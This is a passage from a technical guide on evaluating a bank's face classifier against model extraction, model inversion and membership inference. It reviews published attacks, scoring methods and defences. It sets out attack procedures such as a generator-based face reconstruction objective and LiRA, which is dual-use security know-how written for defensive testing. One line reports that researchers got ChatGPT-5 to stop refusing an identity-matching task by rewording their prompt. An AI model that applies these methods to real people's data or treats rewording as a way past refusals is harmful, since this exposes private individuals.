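Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, directly compared training a substitute on the target's answers with training it on true labels. They gave an attacker a random part of the target's training data and trained substitutes on it using the target's full probabilities, its top answer only, or the true labels. They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on MNLI, a language task in which a model decides how two sentences are logically related. Task accuracy was nearly the same in all three cases, and the substitutes didn't learn any faster from the target's answers than from true labels. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the target served only as a labelling service. However, they measured accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the substitutes also learned the target's mistakes.

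The target's answers help an attacker more when the target has learned from data the attacker can't get. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, using about 130,000 public images from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. A large substitute trained on the public labels agreed with the target on 84.96% of images, by a looser measure based on each model's five most likely classes. Training on the target's answers instead raised agreement to 86.36%. A scorecard that reported 86% without the baseline would attribute to the queries a result that came almost entirely from a public dataset.

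Nobody outside the bank knows which 4,000 people are in its classifier or which name goes with which face, so an attacker without the API could hardly do better than guessing. If a copied model reached 88% agreement, almost all of that agreement would come from the queries. The same score could therefore mean a serious leak at the bank but very little for a classifier of cats and ships.

Shafran and colleagues tested whether unrelated images help an attacker who has some of the real training data copy a classifier. On CIFAR-10, querying the target with these images improved the result by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it. The images helped because the target's outputs for them contained information about how it handles the real task. When the researchers altered the target to give consistent but false outputs for inputs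 it classified with low confidence, most of the benefit disappeared.

This also helps settle a disagreement about output probabilities. *I Stolenly Swear* cites several papers in which attackers did better with probabilities than with labels, while Shafran and colleagues found no real difference for attackers with good data. In their additional tests, probabilities helped somewhat when the attacker had little real data and sent very different inputs. The bank's attacker is in that position, so the tester should run the extraction test both with labels only and with full probabilities before deciding what the API will return.

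Another way to judge the attack is to compare its cost with the cost of labelling the data. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a labelling service would charge about $2,400 for the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. A data-free attack with 20 million queries is cheaper only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who needs only 3,000 queries could pay up to $0.80 for each, but this comparison is a little unfair because fewer queries produce a worse copy. Even with twice as much data, 10% of the training set, the substitute reached only 79.2% accuracy against the target's 95.5%. Queries are more likely to be cheaper than labelling when the data are expensive to label, as medical images are.

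### Evaluation practice

Published extraction results are hard to compare. *I Stolenly Swear* examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker knew about the data, the architecture and the outputs. No group of comparable papers had more than 11 members, and no measure of success appeared in all 47. Only 7 papers mentioned whether the target model had started from *pre-trained* weights, which are parameters already fitted to another dataset, and only 18 did so for the attacker's substitute model.

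It first recommends that researchers state, before the experiment, the attacker's data, the target's outputs, the query budget, what the attacker knows about the architecture, and any use of pre-trained models. The bank's specification covers most of this but omits pre-training. A real attacker would probably start with a public face recognition model, which already distinguishes faces well, so the tester should too, and should name the model. If the tester also uses the target's outputs on a few thousand extra photographs to decide when to stop training, those queries count towards the 100,000.

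*I Stolenly Swear* recommends reporting both accuracy and agreement, along with the target's own accuracy. Researchers should keep a dataset's official test set intact, because taking queries from it leaves a different test set for later comparisons. They should report the number of queries relative to the size of the model or its training set. The bank's budget is half a query per training photograph, within the range of 0.01 to 1 that most published attacks use. Researchers should also run each attack with its components removed one at a time. For example, if an attack uses a special method to select its queries, a run with random queries shows whether that method helps.

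The baselines in these recommendations are earlier attacks under the same threat model, which help decide whether a new attack is an improvement. They don't show how much an attacker would achieve without access to the target. A scorecard also needs that figure, so the bank should add the no-attack comparison to the list.

After the main experiment, researchers should try the attack against existing defences and real services, publish their code, and report attacks that failed. Real services are awkward to test because their owners may change the model without notice, and copying a model may damage the owner's intellectual property even in research. The bank has neither problem because it is testing its own classifier and can freeze the version.

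### Language models

The same test applies, with few changes, to a language model used as a classifier. For MNLI, Shafran and colleagues' target was BERT, an early language model, trained to choose among three labels. A substitute that used a tenth of the target's training data reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for the target. Agreement would be as easy to calculate as it is for pictures.

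Agreement between the copy and the target is much less useful for a model that writes free text. Two correct answers can have almost no words in common, and two nearly identical answers can differ in the one figure that matters. A chatbot that chooses its words partly at random gives different answers when someone asks the same question twice. Counting exact matches would therefore make a good copy look like a failure. Asking a judge whether two answers seem similar can make a poor copy look good, because a copy can pick up the target's tone and format without acquiring its knowledge.

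*I Stolenly Swear* describes work by Gudibande and colleagues, who trained open language models to imitate ChatGPT. The imitations learned its style, but further evaluation showed that they were much less factually accurate. The experiment shows that a tester has to measure each capability separately, but it used older models, so it doesn't establish that imitation would fail today.

Training one language model on another's answers is a form of knowledge distillation, and developers often call it that. A company distilling its own larger model can use the original training data and the model's internal workings, whereas an outsider has only the written answers. The outsider usually starts with an open model that is already quite capable, and that model's score before any imitation is the natural no-attack baseline.

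In a hypothetical example, an open model solves 40% of a set of programming problems and the target solves 80%. After training on 50,000 of the target's answers, the open model solves 50%, so it has closed a quarter of the gap in programming, even if readers can no longer tell its prose from the target's. The tester should also train the same open model on answers to the same questions from another source, such as human experts or a different open model. If that version also reaches 50%, the gain came from practising on the questions, not from the target's answers.

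An attacker may want only one of these capabilities. Okada and colleagues, cited in *I Stolenly Swear*, found that a substitute image classifier scored higher when the same number of queries went to copying only some of the target's classes. If language models behave similarly, an attacker who uses all 50,000 queries on programming will copy that skill better than one who spreads them over every subject. A test that spreads its queries evenly and reports the average would then understate the risk to the capability the owner most wants to protect.

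## Testing resistance to model inversion

A tester can compare an extracted model with the target on thousands of inputs, but an inversion test produces pictures, and somebody has to decide whether they reveal anything about the training data. The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of attack. In one published case, a classifier matched 91% of a set of reconstructed faces to the right person, while a second judge accepted 28% of the same faces. Management can therefore conclude little from the bank's 31% until it knows what did the matching.

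### Two ways to reconstruct a class

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) introduced the simpler procedure. In the version that Liu and colleagues built into ML-Doctor, the tester starts from an image of random noise and reads the probability that the target gives to one chosen class. The tester uses the target's parameters to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect that probability. They then nudge every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeat until the probability passes 0.999 or they have taken 3,000 steps.

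The result is a class representative rather than a training record, because the search favours whatever makes the target more confident, which tends to be what the training images of a class have in common. Liu and colleagues therefore compare the output with the average of all the images in the class. For the CelebA face photographs, they defined eight classes by the presence or absence of heavy make-up, a smile and a slightly open mouth. Each class holds about 6,300 photographs of many different people, so even a perfect result would not show any particular person. At the bank, however, each class holds about fifty photographs of one client, so their average would be a blurred picture of that client.

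The simple procedure mostly fails against deep networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried it on three face recognition networks trained on photographs of 1,000 people. The target networks assigned the resulting images to the intended people, but the images were meaningless patterns, and a separate classifier recognised none of them. A colour image has thousands of pixels, and most of the combinations of pixel values that a network scores highly don't look like faces.

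Zhang and colleagues' solution was to search only among faces. The attacker first trains a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image, on public photographs of other people. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated faces from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realism. The attacker then searches for the list of numbers that minimises

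−*D*(*G*(*z*)) − 100 × log *C*(*G*(*z*))

where *G*(*z*) is the generated face, *D* is the discriminator's realism score and *C* is the probability that the target gives to the chosen person. The first term keeps the image looking like a face, and the second pulls it towards that person. Zhang and colleagues ran the search from five random starting points, for 1,500 steps each, and kept the image with the best second term. The separate classifier recognised the right person in 28%, 44% and 46% of the images from the three networks.

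They also ran the generator without using the target, which is the no-attack baseline for this test. The faces looked realistic, but the classifier matched none of them to the right person. The baseline is higher if the attacker already has a damaged photograph. With the centre of the face blocked out, the generator alone scored 34%, compared with 78% to 82% when the attack also used the target. Under the bank's specification, the attacker has no such pictures, so the baseline should be close to zero, but the tester should still measure it.

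The size of the public dataset mattered less than its source. In a separate test where the attacker started with a higher success rate, cutting the public data from 1,000 people to 100 lowered that rate by 6 or 7 percentage points. Switching to a different collection of photographs lowered it by 30 points against one network, though careful cropping and alignment recovered 19 of them. The specification should therefore state where the bank's 100,000 auxiliary photographs come from and how the tester prepares them.

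### Stronger attacks

Later attacks score far higher, at least by the same kind of measurement. *MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combines 12 inversion attacks and 7 defences in one toolbox and tests most of the attacks against the same face classifier. Zhang and colleagues' original attack scored 15.3%. PPA, a 2022 attack that uses a more powerful generator, scored 84.4%, and PLGMI, from 2023, scored 99.8%.

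Those results are for images 64 pixels on each side. At 224 pixels, PPA and PLGMI both scored above 90%, but the ranking of other attacks changed. The most surprising result on the small images was LOKT's 83.4%, nearly as high as PPA's score. PPA needs the target's parameters, while LOKT receives only the target's top answer, without probabilities. LOKT first trains substitute models on the target's answers and then inverts those, so it combines extraction with inversion. At 224 pixels, its score fell to 32.8%. If the bank's classifier accepts small photographs, its test through the API should include an attack like LOKT.

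Qiu and colleagues also tested five training-time defences against PPA on high-resolution faces. Four of them left the attack's score at about 95% or higher, compared with 97% for an undefended model. One of the four was negative label smoothing, which changes the training labels to weaken the signal an inversion attack follows. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) tested the same defence with the same attack, type of network and face dataset (FaceScrub), but measured only 10.5%. The two studies probably differed in the strength of the defence and other details of training. Qiu and colleagues suspect that their target models leaked more because they were more accurate. The bank therefore can't assume that its own classifier would match a defence's published score.

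The 10.5% was also partly due to the attack's settings. When Smith and colleagues changed the quantity that PPA optimises and multiplied its step size by ten, the score rose to 69.2% on the same defended model and from 82.3% to 96.9% on an undefended one. The changes made less difference on CelebA, where the score against negative label smoothing rose from 34.0% to 35.9%.

Defences that alter the target's outputs after training can improve the bank's API result without affecting its white-box result, because an attacker with the parameters can bypass them.

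### A typical face or an actual photograph

None of these results shows that an attacker recovered a photograph from the training set. Qiu and colleagues say they evaluate the reconstructions as a distribution, not sample by sample. *Variational Model Inversion Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines success as producing realistic, varied samples that accurately describe each class. An attack that returns the same portrait five times reveals less about a client than one that shows the client with different expressions and hairstyles, even if no image matches a real photograph.

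A classifier that identifies clients by the shape of their faces has to contain information about those shapes, which can make it vulnerable to inversion. Zhang and colleagues define a model's predictive power as how much its log-probability for the correct label falls when the input lacks the sensitive features. They prove that greater predictive power brings the best achievable inversion closer to the true distribution of those features, provided the attacker has a good idea of what such features look like in general.

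Earlier theoretical work seems to contradict this, because it concluded that overfitted models are more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues explain that the earlier work concerned features of records in a specific training set and assumed an attacker who already knew the joint distribution of features and labels. ML-Doctor's results for class-level attacks give some support to Zhang and colleagues' account. Inversion tended to work better on models that overfitted less, except on Fashion-MNIST, where Liu and colleagues attribute the different result to the quality of the generator.

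Differential privacy may protect a bank's face classifier from inversion less than the bank expects. The guarantee covers single records, but each client's face appears in about fifty photographs, and the classifier can learn the face without depending much on any one of them. Zhang and colleagues trained handwritten-digit classifiers with differential privacy and found that their attack still beat the generator-only baseline under very strict privacy settings. Tightening the guarantee sometimes made the attack more successful. They couldn't train useful face recognition models with differential privacy, so the digit results don't measure how well it would protect faces.

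The bank can check whether an attack has recovered more than a client's likeness by using the client photographs it has already kept out of the classifier's training. For each reconstruction, the tester can measure the distance to the nearest training photograph of that client and to the nearest of an equal number of held-out ones. If the distances are about the same on average, the attack has recovered only the likeness. If the training photographs are consistently closer, it has recovered something about the photographs themselves.

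### Measuring distance

The oldest measurements compare pixels. For the simple procedure, Liu and colleagues calculate the mean squared error between the reconstruction and the class average, so a lower number means a better attack. But the error depends on how the developers scaled the pixel values. Fashion-MNIST had the highest error of ML-Doctor's four datasets because its pictures are mostly pure black or white, which the scaling turns into −1 or 1. A uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0, would have an error close to 1 on Fashion-MNIST. For a photograph whose average has soft tones between −0.3 and 0.3, the same useless image would have an error below 0.09. Liu and colleagues warn that the errors are comparable only within one dataset. They also couldn't compare the simple procedure with the generator-based one, because they scored the first by pixel error and the second by a classifier's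 accuracy.

Pixel error can also be high even when a person would see the likeness at once. If a reconstruction shows the right face slightly turned or shifted to the left, hardly any pixel will match. Zhang and colleagues used peak signal-to-noise ratio, a version of pixel error in which higher is better. On one network, the simple procedure scored 19.66 when it started from blurred photographs and 18.69 when it started from photographs with the centre blocked out. The first set scored better, but the classifier recognised nobody in it and 14% of the people in the second.

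*Feature distance* is meant to fix this. The tester passes both images through a recognition network and compares the numbers in its second-to-last layer, which describe the content of an image more than its exact pixels. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance to the centre of the person's class and, separately, to the nearest training image. The result depends heavily on the network used. At 224 pixels, LOKT's reconstructions were closer to the real faces than PPA's on Qiu and colleagues' evaluation network (127 against 168), although LOKT's accuracy was 33% and PPA's was 91%. On FaceNet, a separately trained face recognition network, PPA's were closer (1.12 for LOKT against 0.77 for PPA). A team that reports feature distance should use a network trained on other people's faces and keep the same one for every model it compares.

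Realism should be scored separately from all of these. Researchers often report the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of the reconstructed images with those of the real ones, so realistic portraits of people who aren't in the training data could score well. In Qiu and colleagues' small-image test, PPA did better on this metric than PLGMI despite lower accuracy.

### Asking a second classifier

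Most published inversion scores, including all the success percentages above, come from an evaluation classifier. The researchers train it on the same private data as the target but with a different architecture, and count a reconstruction as successful if the classifier assigns it to the right person. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced this method for deep networks, chose a different architecture because a reconstruction can contain meaningless features that happen to suit the target. Their evaluation classifier was 96% accurate on these people.

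Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that giving the evaluation classifier a different architecture from the target isn't enough. An inversion attack searches for an image that the target scores highly, which is also how someone would build an *adversarial example*, an input designed to fool a model. Adversarial examples often fool other models trained on similar data for the same task, such as the evaluation classifier, so the classifier may accept images in which no person would recognize the client.

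To test this, Ho and colleagues used Gemini 2.0, a Google language model that also takes images. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and prompted it to judge whether they showed the same person. On real photographs from FaceScrub, it classified 93.84% of matching pairs and 4.41% of non-matching pairs as the same person. They reassessed 27 combinations of attack, target model and data. Against one FaceScrub model, the evaluation classifier accepted 91.39% of PPA's reconstructions and Gemini accepted 28.37%. The gap was largest when the attacker's generator was trained on museum portraits instead of photographs. In that setting, the classifier accepted 72.50% of another attack's reconstructions and Gemini accepted 1.56%.

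The paper reports a false-positive rate of up to 99%, meaning that the classifier accepted up to 99% of the images Gemini rejected. This is easy to confuse with the share of the classifier's successes that were false. In the case with the highest rate, Gemini rejected only about a quarter of the images, so about 26% of the classifier's successes were false by Gemini's labels. For PPA in the example above, the false-positive rate is lower, at 90%, but about 71% of the successes were false.

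The two judges can also disagree about which defence works. These are the percentages of PPA's reconstructions from one type of network that each judge accepted.

| Defence | Evaluation classifier | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 28.7 |
| Removing some shortcut connections (RoLSS) | 43.5 | 19.5 |
| Freezing layers trained on public data | 34.2 | 25.1 |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.6 | 10.5 |

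Freezing layers removes more than half of the leakage as measured by the classifier, but about an eighth as measured by Gemini. By Gemini's measure, most of the apparent improvement comes from images that no longer fool the classifier.

Ho and colleagues give further evidence that the failed reconstructions work like adversarial examples. One evaluation classifier accepted 89% of them, but matched only 0.94% of real strangers' faces to randomly assigned names. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a stranger has no reason to resemble the named person, while a failed reconstruction may still have the right jaw and eyebrows. The experiment shows that the images carry information from one classifier to another, but part of that information could be visible to people.

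### How good is the new judge?

Human judgement is the obvious check on Gemini, at least when the concern is that somebody will recognise a client. Ho and colleagues took 300 reconstructions from ten setups, showed each to four people, and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed, which excluded the most disputed images. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images in which people had recognised the target, but also 22.88% of those they had rejected. These percentages imply that people accepted 62 images and Gemini accepted 94. In another comparison with human judgement, Gemini's false-positive rate was 15.13% and the evaluation classifier's was 43.70%. Gemini is clearly better than the classifier, but it still overcounts.

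A tester can correct for a judge's mistakes if they know how common the mistakes are. Suppose the judge accepts a share *t* of true likenesses and a share *f* of failures. If it accepts a share *r* of all the reconstructions, then

true success rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Correcting the PPA result of 28.37% for Gemini's error rates on real photographs gives a true rate of about 27%. Using its error rates on reconstructions, taken from the 215 images, gives about 8%. Neither estimate is reliable, since error rates vary between attacks, but the difference shows how much the result depends on whether the judge was tested on photographs or reconstructions. The bank's own 31% came from a classifier. If that classifier accepted failed reconstructions as often as the one in Ho and colleagues' human comparison, false positives alone could account for all of it.

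Smith and colleagues tested the same weakness by scoring the same reconstructions with two classifiers: the usual evaluation classifier and one trained to resist adversarial examples, which relies more on visible features. For an undefended FaceScrub model, accuracy fell from 82.3% with the usual classifier to 46.3% with the second, which is expected if Ho and colleagues are right about false positives. But for a target that had also been trained to resist adversarial examples, accuracy rose from 43.0% to 90.1%. The usual classifier had missed most of that target's leakage, and it ranked the two targets in the wrong order if the second classifier is right.

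Ho and colleagues conclude that researchers have overstated the threat from inversion, but Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers have understated it. No one seems to have replied directly to Ho and colleagues' argument so far. The two conclusions are compatible, because the usual classifier can count false successes from a weak attack while a better attack would produce more real ones. Some of Smith and colleagues' gains are probably genuine, since their adapted attack on the model with negative label smoothing also cut the FaceNet distance to real photographs from 1.217 to 0.796. For one of the adversarially trained models, however, the classifier's score rose from 67.6% to 84.2% without any improvement in the best FaceNet distance, which looks more like a gain in fooling the classifier.

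A sensible procedure for the bank would be to score every reconstruction with both kinds of classifier and have several people judge a random sample of a few hundred, including those on which the classifiers disagree. The sample should also contain real photographs of clients and of strangers, so that the bank can measure how often the human judges are wrong. Also scoring the reconstructions with a face recognition system that has never seen the clients would cover an attacker who plans to run the reconstructed face through a search tool, and so doesn't need a likeness that people can see.

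Ho and colleagues' method sends four training photographs to a multimodal model like Gemini with every question, so a bank that used an outside service would disclose its clients' faces to test whether its classifier reveals them. The bank could run an open model on its own computers. Qwen2.5-VL, the one they tested, classified 88.51% of matching pairs and 5.50% of non-matching pairs as matches. The wording of the question also has to stay fixed, because the measured success rate varied across three phrasings with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. ChatGPT-5 returned refusals for 80% of the matching pairs until the researchers removed the references to identity.

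An evasion test belongs beside the inversion result. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found that, under three well-known inversion defences, models that leaked less were also easier to fool with altered inputs. Smith and colleagues fitted this relationship to the same three defences and an undefended model. After they improved the attack and the evaluator, it predicted leakage fairly well for other defences. The evidence comes only from image classifiers, mostly of faces. But the bank left evasion off its scorecard, so it could adopt a defence, see its inversion score improve, and not notice that the model had become easier to fool, for example with patterned spectacle frames.

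### Embeddings and language models

"Inversion" has a different meaning for text. Many systems store documents as *embeddings*, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and inverting an embedding means reconstructing the text that produced it. If the bank keeps its clients' letters as embeddings for a search tool, a thief who copies the database may be able to read some of the letters, even though none of them was in the training data. Scorers should therefore note on the scorecard whether an inversion line concerns training data or stored inputs.

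A language model that writes free text has no class for each client, so the tester can't ask it for a class representative. For such a model, "inversion" may mean working out a hidden prompt from its answers. It may also mean getting the model to reproduce its training text, which calls for a different test based on memorisation. A language model trained as a classifier is closer to the image case, but the pixel procedure doesn't carry over directly because the tester can't change words in small steps like pixels.

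*Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, recommends combining several measurements because no single one establishes that inversion has happened. For text, it lists perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts the wording, but an invented letter can be fluent enough to score well. Another measurement counts the positions where the tokens (words or parts of words) differ from the original, so one extra word near the start can make an otherwise exact copy look almost entirely wrong. Cosine similarity compares the meanings of the two texts using embeddings, and could give a high score to a reconstruction that says the bank refused a client a loan but has the wrong client and amount.

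The survey also describes a defence for text under which attackers scored only about 4% on recovering the original words, while the protected models kept more than 98% of their performance. Without a no-attack baseline, it's hard to tell how much of the 4% is guesswork, since anyone guessing at a bank letter would get "dear", "account" and "sincerely" right. A more useful test for the bank would count how many of the names, account numbers and amounts in a sample of letters the attacker recovers exactly, and compare that with how many a language model guesses when it knows only that the text is a letter from a bank.

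## Testing for membership leaks and memorised training data

Membership inference tests and tests for memorised text have answers that the tester can look up, whereas an inversion test relies on a judgement about whether a picture looks like a client. In a membership inference test, the tester guesses whether a given record was in the training data, then checks the guess against the developers' files. In a test for memorised text, the tester tries to make a language model reproduce a passage from its training data, then compares the output with the original. Both tests concern individual records, not whole classes.

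Membership can itself be sensitive. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts drug doses, trained on the records of patients with a certain disease. Anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training data learns that person's diagnosis. Membership reveals less in the case of the bank's classifier, because a confident answer already suggests that the person in the photograph is a client. For the bank, a membership test mainly shows whether the classifier has memorised particular photographs.

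### Shadow models and likelihood ratios

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. The simplest attack classifies a record as a member whenever the target's *loss* on it is low, meaning the target gives the correct label a high probability.

The black-box attack in ML-Doctor uses a *shadow model*, a stand-in whose training data the attacker knows. The attacker splits the auxiliary data in two, trains the shadow model on one part, and queries it with both. The attacker then trains a second classifier to tell members of the training set from non-members, using the shadow model's output probabilities and whether its top answer was correct. Finally, the attacker applies this classifier to the target model's outputs.

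Both attacks apply one rule to every record, although some records are much easier to classify than others. Almost any model will be confident about a clear picture of a cat, whether or not the picture was in its training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried the low-loss rule on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the rule treats as the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time.

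Their own attack, the *likelihood ratio attack* or LiRA, compares the target's confidence in a record with what one would expect for that particular record. The tester trains many shadow models and includes the record in the training data of half of them. For each model, the tester takes the probability *p* of the correct label and converts it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because the converted values roughly follow a normal curve. The tester then fits one curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that didn't, and calculates

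Λ = *N*(*c*; μ_in, σ_in²) / *N*(*c*; μ_out, σ_out²)

where *c* is the target's converted confidence and *N* is the height of a normal curve with the given mean and variance. A large ratio points to membership.

Suppose the bank's classifier gives the right name a probability of 99.6% for two photographs, so *c* is 5.5 for both. The first was taken in bad light. Its average *c* is 6 in shadow models trained with it and 2 in those trained without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is about 403, which is strong evidence that the photograph was in the classifier's training data. The second is an ordinary portrait, for which the averages are 6 and 5.5, with the same standard deviations. Its ratio is 0.88, so the same confidence is almost no evidence either way.

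LiRA takes a lot of computing, though less than it sounds. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 at about six minutes each, or roughly a day in total. The same models can be used to test every record, because each record is in a random half of the training sets. The bank's specification already includes thirty training runs for poisoning, so 256 more might be too many, but Carlini and colleagues used only 64 for the larger ImageNet dataset.

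### Why average accuracy hides harm

Older studies usually report *balanced accuracy*, the share of correct guesses when half of the records are members. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. It classifies 50.5% of members and 50% of non-members correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5025. An attack with a 50.25% chance of being right about each record gets the same score, but it can't identify any member with confidence.

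Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the *true-positive rate* (TPR) at a low *false-positive rate* (FPR). The TPR is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the FPR is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. The tester raises the attack's threshold until it flags, say, only 0.1% of non-members, and reports the share of members it still flags. Random guessing would flag 0.1% of members. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10.

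| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Low loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Early shadow-model attack | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Attack on outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack on outliers has the lowest balanced accuracy but identifies at least seven times as many members as the two attacks above it, because it makes confident predictions only about unusual images. ML-Doctor's membership results are also average accuracies, so they don't show whether an attacker could be sure of any individual's membership.

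Another common measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC has the same weakness as balanced accuracy because it averages over all false-positive rates, including those too high to be useful to an attacker.

Even at a low FPR, most accusations can be wrong if few of the candidates are members. At the rates in the table, about 99% of the records that LiRA flags are members if half of the candidates are, but only 46% are if 1% of the candidates are. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) makes a similar point about audits, where a false positive is a false accusation. It also introduces an attack that improves the TPR by more than 25% over strong earlier attacks when the FPR is low, so a new test suite shouldn't treat LiRA as the strongest attack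 available.

Measuring low rates also requires a lot of data. With 1,000 held-out photographs, an FPR of 0.1% means a single mistake. The bank would need about 10,000 photographs to measure it with any precision.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy puts a limit on these rates that holds for every possible attack. The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. Adding one record to the training data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Now let the outcome be "the attack calls this record a member". Its probability is the TPR if the record was in the training data and the FPR if it wasn't, so

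TPR ≤ *e*^ε × FPR + δ

At ε = 1 and an FPR of 0.001, with a negligible δ, no attack can have a TPR above about 0.0027. At ε = 8, the upper bound on TPR is about 3, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 1. For this FPR, the bound stops being informative at about ε = 6.9, although researchers often describe values of ε up to 8 as moderate protection.

A supplier who quotes ε should also say what counts as one record. If the bank's training procedure guarantees ε = 1 for each photograph, the guarantee weakens to ε = 50 for a client with fifty photographs.

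The formula can also be used in reverse, to find a lower bound on ε from an attack's results. If an attack achieves a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 0.1%, then ε must be at least log(500), or about 6.2. This calculation ignores δ and sampling error, but an auditor can use it to catch a faulty implementation when the developers claim a smaller ε.

### Defences that looked private

Many defences come without a guarantee, so the only evidence that they work is that attacks on them fail. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-tested five such defences on CIFAR-10 and found that earlier tests had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

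One reason is that a TPR over a whole dataset is still an average. Aerni and colleagues imagine a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. In a dataset of 50,000 people, it would easily pass the usual test despite giving that person no protection. Real models behave a little like this. Using 20,000 trained models, the researchers measured the risk to each CIFAR-10 image separately. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA's TPR was 4% across the dataset but 99.9% for the most vulnerable image. The images most at risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land.

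Few testers can train 20,000 models, so Aerni and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. They create 500 canaries that resemble the most vulnerable records, add each one to a random half of 64 training sets, and measure the attack only on the canaries. For an undefended model, using 500 images with random wrong labels as canaries gave nearly the same result as the single most vulnerable image. Using the 500 most vulnerable real images gave only 63%, because the risk falls quickly after the first few.

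The attack and the canaries have to suit the defence. The HAMP defence scrambles the model's confidence scores but preserves the ranking of the classes. LiRA, which relies on confidence scores, had a TPR of only 2.1% against it. An attack based only on whether the model correctly classified 18 altered versions of an image had a TPR almost three times as high.

SELENA, another of the five, trains several models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns about each record only from the models that were not trained on it. Mislabelled canaries gave a TPR of 13.8%, which looks fairly safe. When the researchers added a correctly labelled duplicate of each canary, the TPR rose to 52.7%, because the wrong label reached the final model through the duplicate.

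A third defence trains its final model entirely on synthetic images. It seemed one of the most private of the five when the researchers averaged over the dataset, but it was the second worst, at 72.2%, when they tested it with canaries.

Aerni and colleagues also compared the defences with DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy rather than for a strong privacy guarantee. Its ε was above 100 million, which gives no meaningful theoretical guarantee, yet every other defence with similar accuracy had a TPR at least 5.5 times as high. A supplier who advertises a new privacy defence should be able to show that it beats this baseline. However, the experiments cover only one dataset of small images, and DP-SGD also failed to give reasonable privacy when the researchers raised its accuracy to around 92%.

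The bank should report two membership figures. The first can come from attacking the classifier the bank plans to deploy, using ordinary client photographs from inside and outside the training set. The second can come from planting mislabelled photographs in separate training runs, which shows how much the training procedure can leak about the most exposed records.

### Language models and the problem of dates

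A tester needs non-members that differ from the members only in that the model wasn't trained on them. Researchers testing language models often had no such texts, so they used texts written after the model's training data ended. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members.

An attack can do well on such a set by recognising which period a text comes from. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) measured the share of seven-token sequences in non-member Wikipedia articles that also occurred in the training data. The average was 39.3% for articles from the same period and 13.9% for later ones. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compared later articles with held-out articles from the earlier period. The model had trained on neither group, but the attacks still told them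 apart.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested membership inference without using the model. On WikiMIA, a simple classifier that counts words identified 94.7% of members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than any published attack on that set. This no-attack baseline should score close to chance. If a word counter can separate members from non-members, the test set is faulty and attack results on it mean little.

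*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a cleaner test from models whose developers have published the order of their training data. It takes a copy of the model saved partway through training and counts texts already used in training as members and texts still to come as non-members. Because the developers shuffled the data, the two groups come from the same distribution, and word-based classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.51 AUC. Six published attacks scored within 0.01 of that range on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

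These attacks need little compute and no shadow models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA instead and trained more than 4,000 models for it, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters each. LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions, in which a model sees each text once and has about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. The AUC reached 0.753 for a model that saw each text once but had only about a seventh as much text per parameter, and 0.797 for one that went through its data ten times. Fine-tuning with several passes over a small set of documents is therefore likely to leak more than the results for typical training suggest.

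Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) made the most careful measurement so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the second training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for source, length and difficulty. For comparison, they used the institute's own model, which had trained on the same data without the insertions and was a better reference than an outside attacker would ever have.

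When documents appeared once in the training data, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 but caught only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined version caught 8.8%, or 31.4% with a separate threshold for each type of source. When scientific papers were inserted several times, the attack began to catch most of them somewhere between four and eight copies.

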